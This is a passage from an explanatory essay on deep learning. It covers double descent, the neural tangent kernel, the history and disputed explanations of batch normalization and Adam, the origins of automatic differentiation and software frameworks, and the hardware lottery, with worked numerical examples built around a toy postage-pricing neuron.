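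This is more damaging than the arithmetic for AlexNet, which a sharper theorem might have improved. A bound that depends only on the family of functions and the number of examples has to cover both runs. The run with random labels had a training error of 0 and a test error of about 90 percent, so the bound must allow a gap of about 90 points for the run with true labels too, even though that network classifies most new pictures correctly. No refinement of such a bound can explain the difference, so the explanation has to involve the data or the way training selects among the functions that fit. The networks also still did fairly well on true labels after Zhang's team had switched off defences such as data augmentation, so Sutskever's answer was incomplete as well.

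The puzzle extends to kernel methods, the family that includes support vector machines. The abstract of *Fit Without Fear*, a talk at CBMM, an MIT research centre, reports that classical kernel methods can also fit their training data almost exactly and still generalize.

### Double descent

Textbooks taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that test error can rise to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, then fall again as the model grows further, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern in deep networks.

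The postage neuron shows why the peak occurs. Suppose it learns from two parcels. The first weighs 2 kg and costs 3 euros. The second weighs 2.2 kg and should cost 3.30 euros, but a clerk has written 3.60. The neuron has two adjustable numbers, so only one pair of values, w = 3 and b = −3, fits both parcels exactly. With these values, it predicts 9 euros for a 4 kg parcel that should cost 6. The clerk's 30-cent mistake leads to a 3-euro error because the only exact fit has to reproduce the mistake.

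A model with far more parameters than examples can fit the examples perfectly in many ways, and training tends to reach a fit with small weights, which swings less between the examples. Mathematicians have worked this out for simple linear models, but for deep networks it is a plausible explanation of what experimenters have observed. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second fall in error to well-chosen inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others. It also cites later work by Belkin and others in which the error curve can have any number of peaks, depending on the data and the algorithm, so a larger model is not always better after the first peak.

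### The neural tangent kernel

Kernels returned in 2018, this time as a way to explain neural networks. Arthur Jacot and colleagues asked how a training step on one example changes the output for another. The answer depends on how sensitive each output is to each weight. For two inputs x and x′, multiply the two sensitivities to each weight and add up the products:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope of output for x) × (slope of output for x′)

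This is the neural tangent kernel. In the postage neuron, raising w by 1 raises the output by the parcel's weight, and raising b by 1 raises it by 1. The kernel for parcels of weight x and x′ is therefore x × x′ + 1, which gives 5 for the 2 kg parcel with itself and 9 for the 2 kg and 4 kg parcels. Training raised the price of the 2 kg parcel from 1 euro to 3, so the price of the 4 kg parcel must rise by 2 × 9/5 = 3.60 euros, from 2.00 to 5.60. This matches the price the trained neuron gave, and calculating it from the kernel requires no training.

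In a real network, the sensitivities change as the weights change, so the kernel changes too. Jacot's group proved that the kernel stays fixed when the layers become infinitely wide and the starting weights are set in the usual way. Each weight then moves so little that training reduces to a kernel method, whose result can be calculated. Simon and colleagues explain that researchers can accurately predict the test error of such networks, and that the simplified networks reproduce double descent.

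The return is only partial, because a network in this state barely changes its internal features, and learning features was neural networks' advantage over support vector machines. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 30, its weights barely moved even though the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the three neurons it was imitating. Theorists call the first behaviour lazy and the second rich. Kernel predictions also tend to overstate how much data a network needs. Later research on infinitely wide networks that do learn features led to a rule that engineers can use to transfer hyperparameters from small models to large ones.

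### Did existing theory already explain it?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these results needed no new theory of generalization. He agrees that the VC dimension cannot explain them. But statisticians had other bounds, one dating from 1984, that depend on which function training picks and not on how many functions it could have picked. Before seeing any data, assign every possible function a probability P. Then for error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ:

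test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

If functions with longer descriptions get lower probabilities, ln(1/P) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the trained function. So one can train a network, compress it and put the file size into the formula. At 32 bits per weight, AlexNet takes up 1.92 billion bits, which makes the square root about 24, too large to be a useful bound. With 1.2 million pictures, a compression method chosen in advance would have to shrink the network to about 430 kilobytes to bring the square root below 1. At 12.5 kilobytes, the square root would be about 0.17. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds this way for models with millions and even billions of weights.

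Wilson also reproduces the puzzling behaviour in well-understood models. One is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a kernel method, reproduces Zhang's results, fitting noisy labels perfectly while generalizing reasonably well. Wilson blames textbooks for the surprise. A standard one from 2006 recommended polynomials of intermediate size, and he traces that advice to a poor choice of penalty that other researchers had already improved on in 2000.

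Wilson makes a good case that large models did not overturn statistics, but a weaker one that existing theory explains deep learning. His bound depends on the compressed size of the trained network, which is known only after training. It does not explain why gradient descent should find compressible functions. Simon and colleagues list that question among their open problems, and say that theorists have precisely characterized the preference for simple functions only in very specific settings. The first informative bounds for networks with many more weights than examples date from 2017, five years after AlexNet. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he counts feature learning among the things that still set it apart.

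### Learning mechanics and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues offered five lines of evidence that a theory of deep learning is coming. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics. It aims to predict average quantities, such as the loss, accurately rather than to give guarantees for the worst case.

| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly | Without the nonlinear step, a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first |
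| Limits of infinite size | Infinitely wide networks are either lazy or rich |
| Simple laws for measured quantities | Loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute |
| Separating the effects of hyperparameters | Doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step leaves training almost unchanged |
| Behaviour shared by different networks | Image generators of different designs turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures |

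One of the laws concerns the learning rate. The postage neuron's loss has a curvature of 10 in its steepest direction, so gradient descent overshoots further at every step once the learning rate exceeds 2/10 = 0.2. This is why 0.25 failed and 0.05 worked. In a large network the curvature changes during training. Experiments published in 2021 showed that it rises until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays near that value. Theorists explained a year later why it stays there, but they still can't explain why it rises in realistic networks. This theory is developing from observations of a technology that already works, as thermodynamics did.

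Simon and colleagues also answer five objections. The first is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's success is recent and that other sciences also took decades. The second is that solvable toy models may never lead to an understanding of language models. They answer that partial theories of single components are already useful. The third is that only high-level behaviour matters. They compare the levels of study to physics, biology and psychology, all of which people need. They accept the fourth objection, that a theory of data is also necessary. The last is that AI will understand itself before people do. They expect human experts to stay involved, and they argue that overseeing AI systems requires a theory people can follow.

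*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response posted on an online forum, disputes the theory's usefulness more than its existence. It says that this research has mainly produced more research explaining facts already known from experiment, and reports that engineers say the theory has not helped with large language models. The exception is the rule for transferring hyperparameters, which the reviewer thinks people could also have found by experiment or from a toy model. The report of what engineers say is second-hand, but it fits with Simon and colleagues' admission that theory plays little part in daily practice. The toy-model argument is weaker, since a rule derived from a toy model still comes from theory.

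A commenter on the review suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of training cannot explain the largest models, the complexity may lie in the data. The reviewer replied that Zhang's experiment had shown years earlier that a theory must account for what the network is learning, and doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful in practice.

### The four questions

Support vector machines came mostly from theory. The margin algorithm and the kernel trick were both 1960s mathematics, and researchers already had a reason to expect wide margins to generalize when Boser wrote his program. Even so, the last step was an experiment that he ran over Vapnik's objections. Progress was limited by a lack of understanding, since the algorithm and the trick had existed for more than twenty years before anybody combined them.

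This science-led case is weakest on prediction. VC theory gives an upper bound on test error that holds for any data, but the bound is usually far above the measured error. It could not have predicted the error rates of the support vector machines that won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011. The theory also did not predict that neural networks would do worse, and it made no prediction for one the size of AlexNet. Many researchers still treated the lack of a guarantee as a reason not to try such networks.

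## Batch normalization and Adam, which worked before they were explained

After 2012, few people still avoided neural networks for lacking theoretical guarantees, but researchers who invented a training method usually offered a reason why it should work. In the winter of 2014 to 2015, two groups published methods that most of the field went on to use. Batch normalization came with a causal explanation, and Adam with a mathematical proof. Other researchers later found strong evidence against the explanation and an error in the proof, but people kept using both methods.

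### Batch normalization step by step

Large networks do not learn from the whole training set at once. At each step they process a small batch of examples, often a few dozen, which gives a rough estimate of the slope at a fraction of the cost. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), two researchers at Google, gave the batch a second use. For every neuron, the network does the following:

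1. It calculates the neuron's total, meaning the sum of its weighted inputs, for each example in the batch.
2. It finds the mean and standard deviation of these totals.
3. It subtracts the mean from each total and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It multiplies the result by a number γ and adds a number β, both of which training adjusts like weights.

Suppose a neuron's totals for four pictures are 3, 3, 7 and 7. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Multiplying by γ = 2 and adding β = 5 restores the original totals, so the extra steps don't limit what the network can compute. After training, the network uses averages from the training data instead of the batch's mean and standard deviation, so its answer for one picture doesn't depend on the others.

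Ioffe and Szegedy suspected that deep networks train slowly because the weights of each layer change at every step, so the next layer has to keep adjusting to a new mix of inputs. They called this internal covariate shift. Researchers had known since the 1990s that networks learn faster from normalized data, and Ioffe and Szegedy extended normalization to every layer.

Ioffe and Szegedy's first attempts at normalization failed because they normalized outside the gradient calculation. Gradient descent would raise a neuron's bias, the normalization would cancel the increase, and the bias would keep growing without affecting the loss. They then made the normalization part of the network, so that backpropagation took it into account.

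They tested the method on Inception, an image network with 13.6 million weights, using the ImageNet contest data.

| Version of Inception | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Learning rate 5 times higher, plus other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Learning rate 30 times higher, plus the same changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

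People usually quote the 14-fold speed-up in the third row. Batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The rest came from changes that it made possible, including a higher learning rate and the removal of dropout, and Ioffe and Szegedy did not separate the effects of these changes. The higher learning rate would not have worked without batch normalization. When they raised the original network's learning rate fivefold, its weights grew too large for the computer to represent.

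Averaging the predictions of six such networks gave a top-5 error of 4.8 percent on the contest's test set, slightly below the 5.1 percent Karpathy had scored by hand. In 2025 Ioffe and Szegedy won the Test of Time award of ICML, one of the field's main conferences.

### Injecting the shift on purpose

Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence for their explanation came from a small network that read handwritten digits. They plotted the inputs to one typical neuron during training, and these drifted a great deal without batch normalization and much less with it. The plots show that stable inputs and fast training went together, but not that one caused the other. Even so, other researchers soon treated the explanation as established. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) proposed a new method to solve the "important problem" that it said Ioffe and Szegedy had identified.

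Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by creating the shift deliberately. They trained an image network with batch normalization and added random noise right after each normalization, changing the noise's mean and spread at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in an ordinary network without batch normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the batch-normalized network without noise, and much better than the ordinary one. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all.

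Santurkar's team also measured internal covariate shift in a way closer to the original idea than a shifting mean, as the change in a layer's gradient when the layers before it update. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than networks without it. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear steps, the ordinary version had almost none. The normalized version trained far better, even though its gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated.

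Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. A large step goes wrong if the slope changes sharply along the way. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less along a step in the normalized network than in the ordinary one, which would explain why higher learning rates are safe. They also proved that adding one normalization layer improves certain bounds on how steep and how curved the loss can be. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, presents a similar result but notes that the large reduction in steepness holds only "in certain situations".

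The experiments are stronger evidence against the old explanation than for the new one. Santurkar's team changed the stability of the inputs directly and found that training speed hardly depended on it. They did not do the same for smoothness, for example by roughening the surface while keeping the normalization. They did try three other ways of normalizing, which all made the surface smoother and trained about as well as batch normalization, even though they gave the layers less stable inputs than a network without normalization has. They concluded that batch normalization's benefit might be "somewhat serendipitous". The question was still open enough in 2025 that part of the award talk covered later research for and against the various explanations, according to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blogger's notes on the talk.

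### How Adam updates a weight

Ordinary gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight, which is a problem when some slopes are thousands of times steeper than others. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight, one of its recent slopes and one of their squares:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × slope

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × slope²

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m ÷ √v

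The full rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero. The average m, called momentum, smooths out the noise between batches. Dividing by √v cancels the scale of the slopes, so a weight rarely moves by more than about the learning rate in one step.

In the postage example, the first slopes were −8 for w and −4 for b. With the corrections, m ÷ √v is −1 for both on the first step, so w and b each rise by the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.25 left the neuron permanently stuck under ordinary gradient descent, but Adam's first step at that rate only raises the predicted price from 1 euro to 1.75. Multiplying the loss by 100 would not change the step. This insensitivity to scale makes it much easier to guess a good learning rate, and Kingma and Ba recommended 0.001 as a default.

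Adam combined existing methods. AdaGrad, published in 2011, divides each step by the accumulated size of all past slopes, so its steps keep shrinking and can become too small to be useful. RMSProp, which Hinton and a student had circulated without a formal paper, divides by an average of recent slopes instead. Adam added momentum and a correction for the early steps.

### The error in the proof

Kingma and Ba also claimed to prove that, for convex losses, Adam's average regret shrinks to zero in proportion to 1 ÷ √(number of steps). Regret is the total loss the method has incurred so far minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of weights in hindsight. They said that the analysis does not apply to networks with several layers, because their losses are non-convex. For those networks, their evidence was that Adam often beat other methods in experiments.

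*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), first presented in 2018, identified the mistake. The proof assumes that the effective learning rate, meaning the learning rate divided by √v, never rises. This is true of AdaGrad but not of Adam, whose v falls whenever recent slopes are small.

Their counterexample has a single number x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on every third step and −x on the other two, where C is any number above 2. If C = 3, the losses over three steps add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent gets there because the slopes are 3, −1 and −1, which add up to 1. Adam behaves differently when run without momentum and with the decay rate for its average of squared slopes set to 0.1 instead of 0.999. Its steps settle into a cycle in which the slope of 3 moves x left by about 1.05 times the learning rate,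 and the two slopes of −1 move it right by about 0.76 and 0.97 times the learning rate. Adam shrinks the one large, informative slope to roughly the size of the others, so x drifts to +1, the worst possible value.

The 0.1 is far from the default, and Reddi's team agree that values close to 1 help in practice. But they also proved that for any fixed settings of the usual kind, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. They proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far so that the effective learning rate can't rise. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) reported an error in AMSGrad's proof too, and supplied a new proof.

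None of this changed practice much. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad despite its weaker guarantees. The same survey cites a 2025 theorem that, for a class of simple convex problems with random data, Adam converges to the true minimum only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which few real datasets are. People use Adam because its default settings work well on many different problems, as *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes, and they never relied on the proof.

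*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends AdamW as an improvement on Adam. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, separately from the slope calculation. The survey suggests gradient descent with momentum as the baseline when test performance matters most. AdamW has been the usual choice for language models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a newer optimizer with roots in theory. Developers of the largest closed models rarely disclose what they use.

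### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley received an award for a decade-old paper on approximating kernel methods. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi said that machine learning had become a form of alchemy, because researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail (Hutson, 2018, *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*). Batch normalization was one of his examples.

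Yann LeCun replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the charge insulting and wrong, because working devices have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He cited the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane, radio and the computer. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared Rahimi's complaint to blaming James Watt for not being Carnot.

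LeCun's list is less impressive than it looks because, as with Newcomen's engine, each entry depends on which theory one counts as missing. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism predicted radio waves more than twenty years before anyone produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before any electronic computer existed.

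The two sides were also closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that they had not meant the word as an insult, and that Rahimi had accidentally skipped a line in his talk praising batch normalization. They wanted better experiments more than they wanted more theorems. They complained that researchers had come to treat "beating benchmarks" as the only kind of experiment, and they called for controlled experiments like those physicists run. They did not want anyone to invent less. They also corrected one of their examples. A network that had seemed to fail because of a small change in rounding had really failed because a software bug rounded Adam's 0.999 up to 1, which caused divisions by zero. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that the problem was one of teaching, since newcomers see experienced researchers do things that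 look like magic.

A more precise complaint came from Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who used both methods as examples. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list four bad habits:

- presenting speculation as explanation;
- failing to identify which change produced an improvement;
- "mathiness", or using mathematics to impress rather than clarify;
- misusing technical words.

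Lipton and Steinhardt use batch normalization as an example of speculation. Ioffe and Szegedy claimed that it works by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs during training. They never said how to measure the shift, so nobody could check the claim as stated, yet a paper published the same year called it "well known" that the shift makes networks hard to train. Lipton and Steinhardt give Adam as an example of mathiness, because its paper includes a theorem about convex problems that was perhaps unnecessary in a paper about non-convex ones. They also criticise their own papers, and Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising him to add equations because reviewers find them convincing. They consider the dropout paper a better model because it compares dropout to sexual reproduction but keeps the comparison in a section labelled "Motivation".

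This complaint is fairer than the charge of alchemy. Ioffe and Szegedy, like Kingma and Ba, carefully measured how well their method worked, but their account of why it worked was weak. Only three years later, Santurkar's team refuted the explanation of batch normalization with the sort of simple, controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht wanted. The team cited Rahimi and Recht's talk and thanked both men for comments on a draft.

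### Training at the edge of stability

A later case shows that experiments can produce explanations as well as rule them out. It concerns the law, mentioned under learning mechanics, that the sharpness of the loss (its steepest curvature) settles near 2 divided by the learning rate.

The number 2 comes from a short calculation. For a loss of ½sx², where x is an adjustable number and s is the sharpness, the slope is sx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηs)x. If s is below 2/η, x shrinks towards the minimum, but if s is above 2/η, x changes sign and grows at every step. Textbooks therefore advised choosing a learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, as if the sharpness were fixed.

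Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found otherwise when they trained networks on the whole training set at every step. At a learning rate of 0.05, the sharpness would reach about 40, and at 0.01, about 200. After that, the loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. The textbook calculation predicts instead that the jumps will grow without limit.

A toy version of the theorists' explanation for why the sharpness stays there uses the same calculation but lets training adjust s as well as x. The slope of ½sx² with respect to s is ½x², which is never negative, so gradient descent lowers s, and does so faster when x swings widely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. If s starts at 21 and x at 1, x swings to −1.1, then 1.2, then −1.3, and reaches 1.8 after ten steps. By then s has fallen to 19.9, and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, the still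 unexplained rise keeps pushing the sharpness back up. Simon and colleagues compare regularities of this kind to Kepler's and Boyle's laws.

These results complicate the smoothness explanation of batch normalization. If the learning rate helps determine how sharp the loss surface becomes, smoothness can't depend only on the network's design.

### Where the two methods stand on the four questions

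Both ideas came mainly from earlier techniques. Batch normalization extended the known trick of normalizing a network's inputs to every layer, and Adam combined AdaGrad with RMSProp. Theory played a larger part in Adam, because AdaGrad had a sound guarantee for convex problems. A false explanation helped lead to batch normalization, because Ioffe and Szegedy normalized inside the network to reduce shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs.

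Neither batch normalization nor Adam had a correct explanation of its overall success when it appeared, but Ioffe and Szegedy correctly explained part of why batch normalization works. They showed that multiplying a neuron's weights by ten leaves its normalized output unchanged and makes the gradient for those weights ten times smaller, which helps explain why high learning rates do not make the weights explode.

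It is harder to say what was scarce. Both methods need only a few lines of code, and neither had to wait for a bigger dataset. One plausible answer is that few people needed them until networks became large enough for slow, fragile training to be a serious problem. Selection may also have helped Adam succeed. Rahimi and Recht point out that practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent or Adam can train them, so a better optimizer can do worse on those networks. In 2017 Ashia Wilson, Roelofs, Recht and colleagues reported in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that networks trained with methods like Adam often did significantly worse on new data than networks trained with ordinary gradient descent. They urged practitioners to reconsider using these methods, but Adam stayed popular.

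Kingma and Ba could predict only a little about Adam from theory. They correctly expected it to match AdaGrad on a convex problem with many rare features, classifying film reviews by the words in them. For deep networks, they had only experimental evidence. Ioffe and Szegedy predicted that batch normalization would speed up training by making the inputs to each layer more stable. Training did speed up, but Santurkar and colleagues later found that batch-normalized networks trained just as fast when added noise made those inputs unstable.

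## Automatic differentiation and open software frameworks

Batch normalization and Adam both depend on calculating how the loss changes with every weight. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy still derived the formulas for passing these slopes back through their normalization step by hand, and printed them in their paper. Researchers rarely have to do this today because their software calculates the slopes for almost any network they can program. It uses automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each step of a program in turn. The rules are more than three centuries old, and a Finnish student described the efficient way of applying them in 1970. Most machine learning researchers began to use general-purpose tools for automatic differentiation only in the 2010s.

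### One pass forward and one pass back

Automatic differentiation relies mainly on the chain rule. If a small rise in one number raises a second by twice as much, and a rise in the second raises a third by three times as much, then the third rises six times as much as the first. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation applies this rule from the end of a calculation back to its start.

The postage neuron started with w = 0.5 and b = 0, and the parcel weighed 2 kg and cost 3 euros to post. Calculating the loss takes four steps.

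| Step | Result | Slope of the loss with respect to that result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply w by the parcel's weight, 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Add b | 1 | −4 |
| Subtract the true price, 3 | −2 | −4 |
| Square | 4 | 1 |

The program fills in the results from top to bottom in the forward pass and stores them, then fills in the slopes from bottom to top in the backward pass. The loss has a slope of 1 with respect to itself. The slope of a square is twice the number being squared, and the stored number is −2, so the next slope up is −4. Adding and subtracting leave the slope unchanged, so b gets −4 as well. Multiplication scales the slope by the other factor, so w gets −4 × 2 = −8. Gradient descent used these two slopes in the first section.

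When a number affects the result by several routes, the program adds up their contributions. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) use the function ln(x) + xy − sin(y) at x = 2 and y = 5 as an example in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, a survey they later updated. The slope for x is ½ through the logarithm plus 5 through the product, or 5.5. The same backward pass gives the slope for y, 1.716.

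### Why millions of slopes cost so little

Each forward step leads to a small, fixed amount of backward work. For a multiplication, the program does one multiplication going forward and two going back, where it multiplies the incoming slope by each of the two factors. A calculation made of multiplications and additions therefore needs about three times as many multiplications with its slopes as without them, however many weights it has. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle. For a wider set of operations, Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed limit of six times the work of the original calculation and a typical figure of two to three times.

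The simplest alternative is numerical differencing, which means changing one weight slightly, running the network again and measuring the change in the loss. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 4 to 3.9204, which gives a slope of −7.96 instead of −8. Smaller changes give more accurate slopes until rounding errors outweigh the gain. Baydin and colleagues point out that deep learning could tolerate errors of this kind, but the main problem is that every weight needs its own run. AlexNet's 60 million weights would need 60 million runs for one step of gradient descent, while reverse mode needs the equivalent of about three. A step that takes one second in reverse mode would take about 230 days.

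Baydin's team timed reverse mode and differencing on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. Computing the slopes in reverse mode took about twice as long as computing the formula itself, whether it had 8 variables or 50. Differencing took 7 times as long as the formula for 8 variables and 29 times as long for 50.

Reverse mode is fast but uses a lot of memory, because the program has to keep the result of every step until the backward pass reaches it. This is one reason training a large network takes much more memory than running it. A program can save memory by throwing away some results and recalculating them later.

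Computer algebra systems can also compute derivatives, by turning one formula into another. But the new formula can be exponentially longer than the original, and the method needs a formula to start from. Automatic differentiation works with numbers and follows the steps the program ran, so it can handle loops and branches.

### A method with many inventors

Engineers in other fields used the idea before machine learning researchers did. In 1960 Henry Kelley published a precursor in control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft, and Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus developed it further. According to Schmidhuber, their methods passed slopes from each stage of a process back to the one before and did not provide for links that skip a stage. Griewank reports that Gerardi Ostrowski used reverse mode in models of chemical processes around 1965.

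Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970, in his master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. He says the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park. He wanted to know how much a rounding error at each step of a calculation changes the final answer, which the slopes in the table show. If the computer stores −1.99 instead of −2 at the third step, the loss will be off by about −4 × 0.01 = −0.04. Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to calculate slopes, and little came of it until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

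In the meantime other people kept finding reverse mode. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 thesis and in 1982 proposed using it to train neural networks. In 1980 Bernt Speelpenning wrote the first program that ran the whole procedure automatically. In 1982 the mathematician Philip Wolfe was still correcting the "common misconception" that calculating the slopes of a function of n variables takes n + 1 times as much computation as calculating the function. Griewank himself rediscovered reverse mode in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose slopes could not be calculated with about as much computation as the function itself.

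David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. Backpropagation is reverse mode applied to a network's loss, so the method was not new. Their experiments showed that it could produce useful features in a network's inner layers. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was by then about a thousand times cheaper than in 1970. He complains that several people who republished the method in the 1980s failed to cite its inventors. The omission may not have been deliberate. Baydin and colleagues report that Rumelhart's group learned of David Parker's 1985 version only after making their own discovery, and that Werbos's work was overlooked until Parker found it.

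Even after 1986, machine learning researchers mostly knew backpropagation as a way to train neural networks, a special case of automatic differentiation, while specialists in differentiation were studying how to transform any program. Baydin and colleagues write that the two fields had "largely been unaware of each other" until very recently. People who invented new kinds of model put considerable effort into deriving slopes on paper and then programming them, which was slow and error-prone. As late as 2016, one group used numerical differencing to pass slopes through a program that draws scenes.

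### From SN to PyTorch

In 1987 the neural network researchers Yann LeCun and Léon Bottou began writing one such tool, SN, which Bottou describes as basically a Lisp interpreter with fast numerical routines for training networks. *SN* (Bottou and LeCun, 1988) describes the first version. SN later became Lush. According to the Lush website, LeCun's convolutional network LeNet and some of the first support vector machines were SN programs. Engineers also built the banks' cheque reader with SN. Baydin and colleagues name SN and Lush as the first production systems to combine efficient neural networks, a general programming language and automatic differentiation.

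SN did not spread through the whole field, and Krizhevsky still wrote AlexNet's graphics card code by hand. Later systems, called frameworks, each spared researchers some of this work.

| Framework | Year | Work that researchers could now skip |
|---|---|---|
| Torch | 2002 | Programming common learning algorithms from scratch |
| Theano | 2010 | Deriving slopes by hand and writing code for graphics cards |
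| Caffe | 2014 | Writing a program for a standard image network, since a settings file was enough |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | Dividing the work among many machines |
| PyTorch | 2017 | Describing the whole calculation before running it |
| JAX | 2018 | Rewriting a function to get its slopes, process a batch or run on another chip |

With Theano, Caffe and the early TensorFlow, a researcher first described the network in a special mini-language, and the framework then ran the description. This let the framework rearrange the calculation to make it faster, but loops were awkward and mistakes were hard to trace. PyTorch users instead write an ordinary Python program. The framework records each operation as it runs, then works backward through the record to find the slopes, as in the postage table. A researcher can therefore change the network's structure from one example to the next. PyTorch became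 the usual choice for research, while Google trained its Gemini models with JAX.

These frameworks are free to download and include batch normalization and Adam as ready-made components. A researcher can add either with a line of code, without reading Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation or Kingma and Ba's proof. That probably helps explain why the later refutations of both changed practice so little.

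### The hardware lottery

Tools also affect which ideas people pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the long neglect of deep neural networks. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled instructions one after another and often waited for data from memory, so they were slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Several specialised parallel computers of the period were built for logic programming instead. Later experiments showed how much the hardware mattered. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards.

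Hooker also describes a software lottery. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured Lisp and Prolog, which suit rules and logic but, she writes, made neural networks cumbersome to program. SN is a partial counterexample because it was based on Lisp. Bottou and LeCun got around the problem by adding fast numerical routines, so the months of programming needed to make Lisp usable were a bigger obstacle than the language itself.

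It is harder to establish whether a lottery is happening now. Hooker admits that it is difficult to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The answer became clear for neural networks when graphics cards became available and old designs began to win, but no such test exists for ideas that may be losing today.

Her best evidence comes from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) by Barham and Isard, who had worked on capsule networks, in which small groups of neurons represent an object's parts and how they are positioned. These networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on graphics cards. Frameworks get their speed from a few large routines, such as convolution, that experts have tuned by hand, and the capsule calculations did not match any of them. Tools that generate new routines automatically were not good enough. In one test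 on an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching produced code eight times slower than it could have been. The best option was to break the capsule calculation into operations that the frameworks already supported, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary.

Programmers would like to refer to the dimensions of their data by name, such as "height", instead of by position. Barham and Isard explain that this is hard to add because the tuned routines require data in a fixed order, and nobody has much reason to write more flexible routines while all the programs use the fixed ones.

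Capsule networks may have failed for other reasons, however. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) disputed one of their main supposed advantages, and researchers did not manage to scale them to larger datasets despite much effort. The slow code shows that unusual designs are harder to try, but not that capsule networks were the better design.

Other objections question how much harm the lottery does. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that a good fit with existing hardware can speed up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that people can test immediately, as happened with AlexNet. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware, for example by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available. Google had already designed chips specifically for neural networks by the time Hooker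 wrote.

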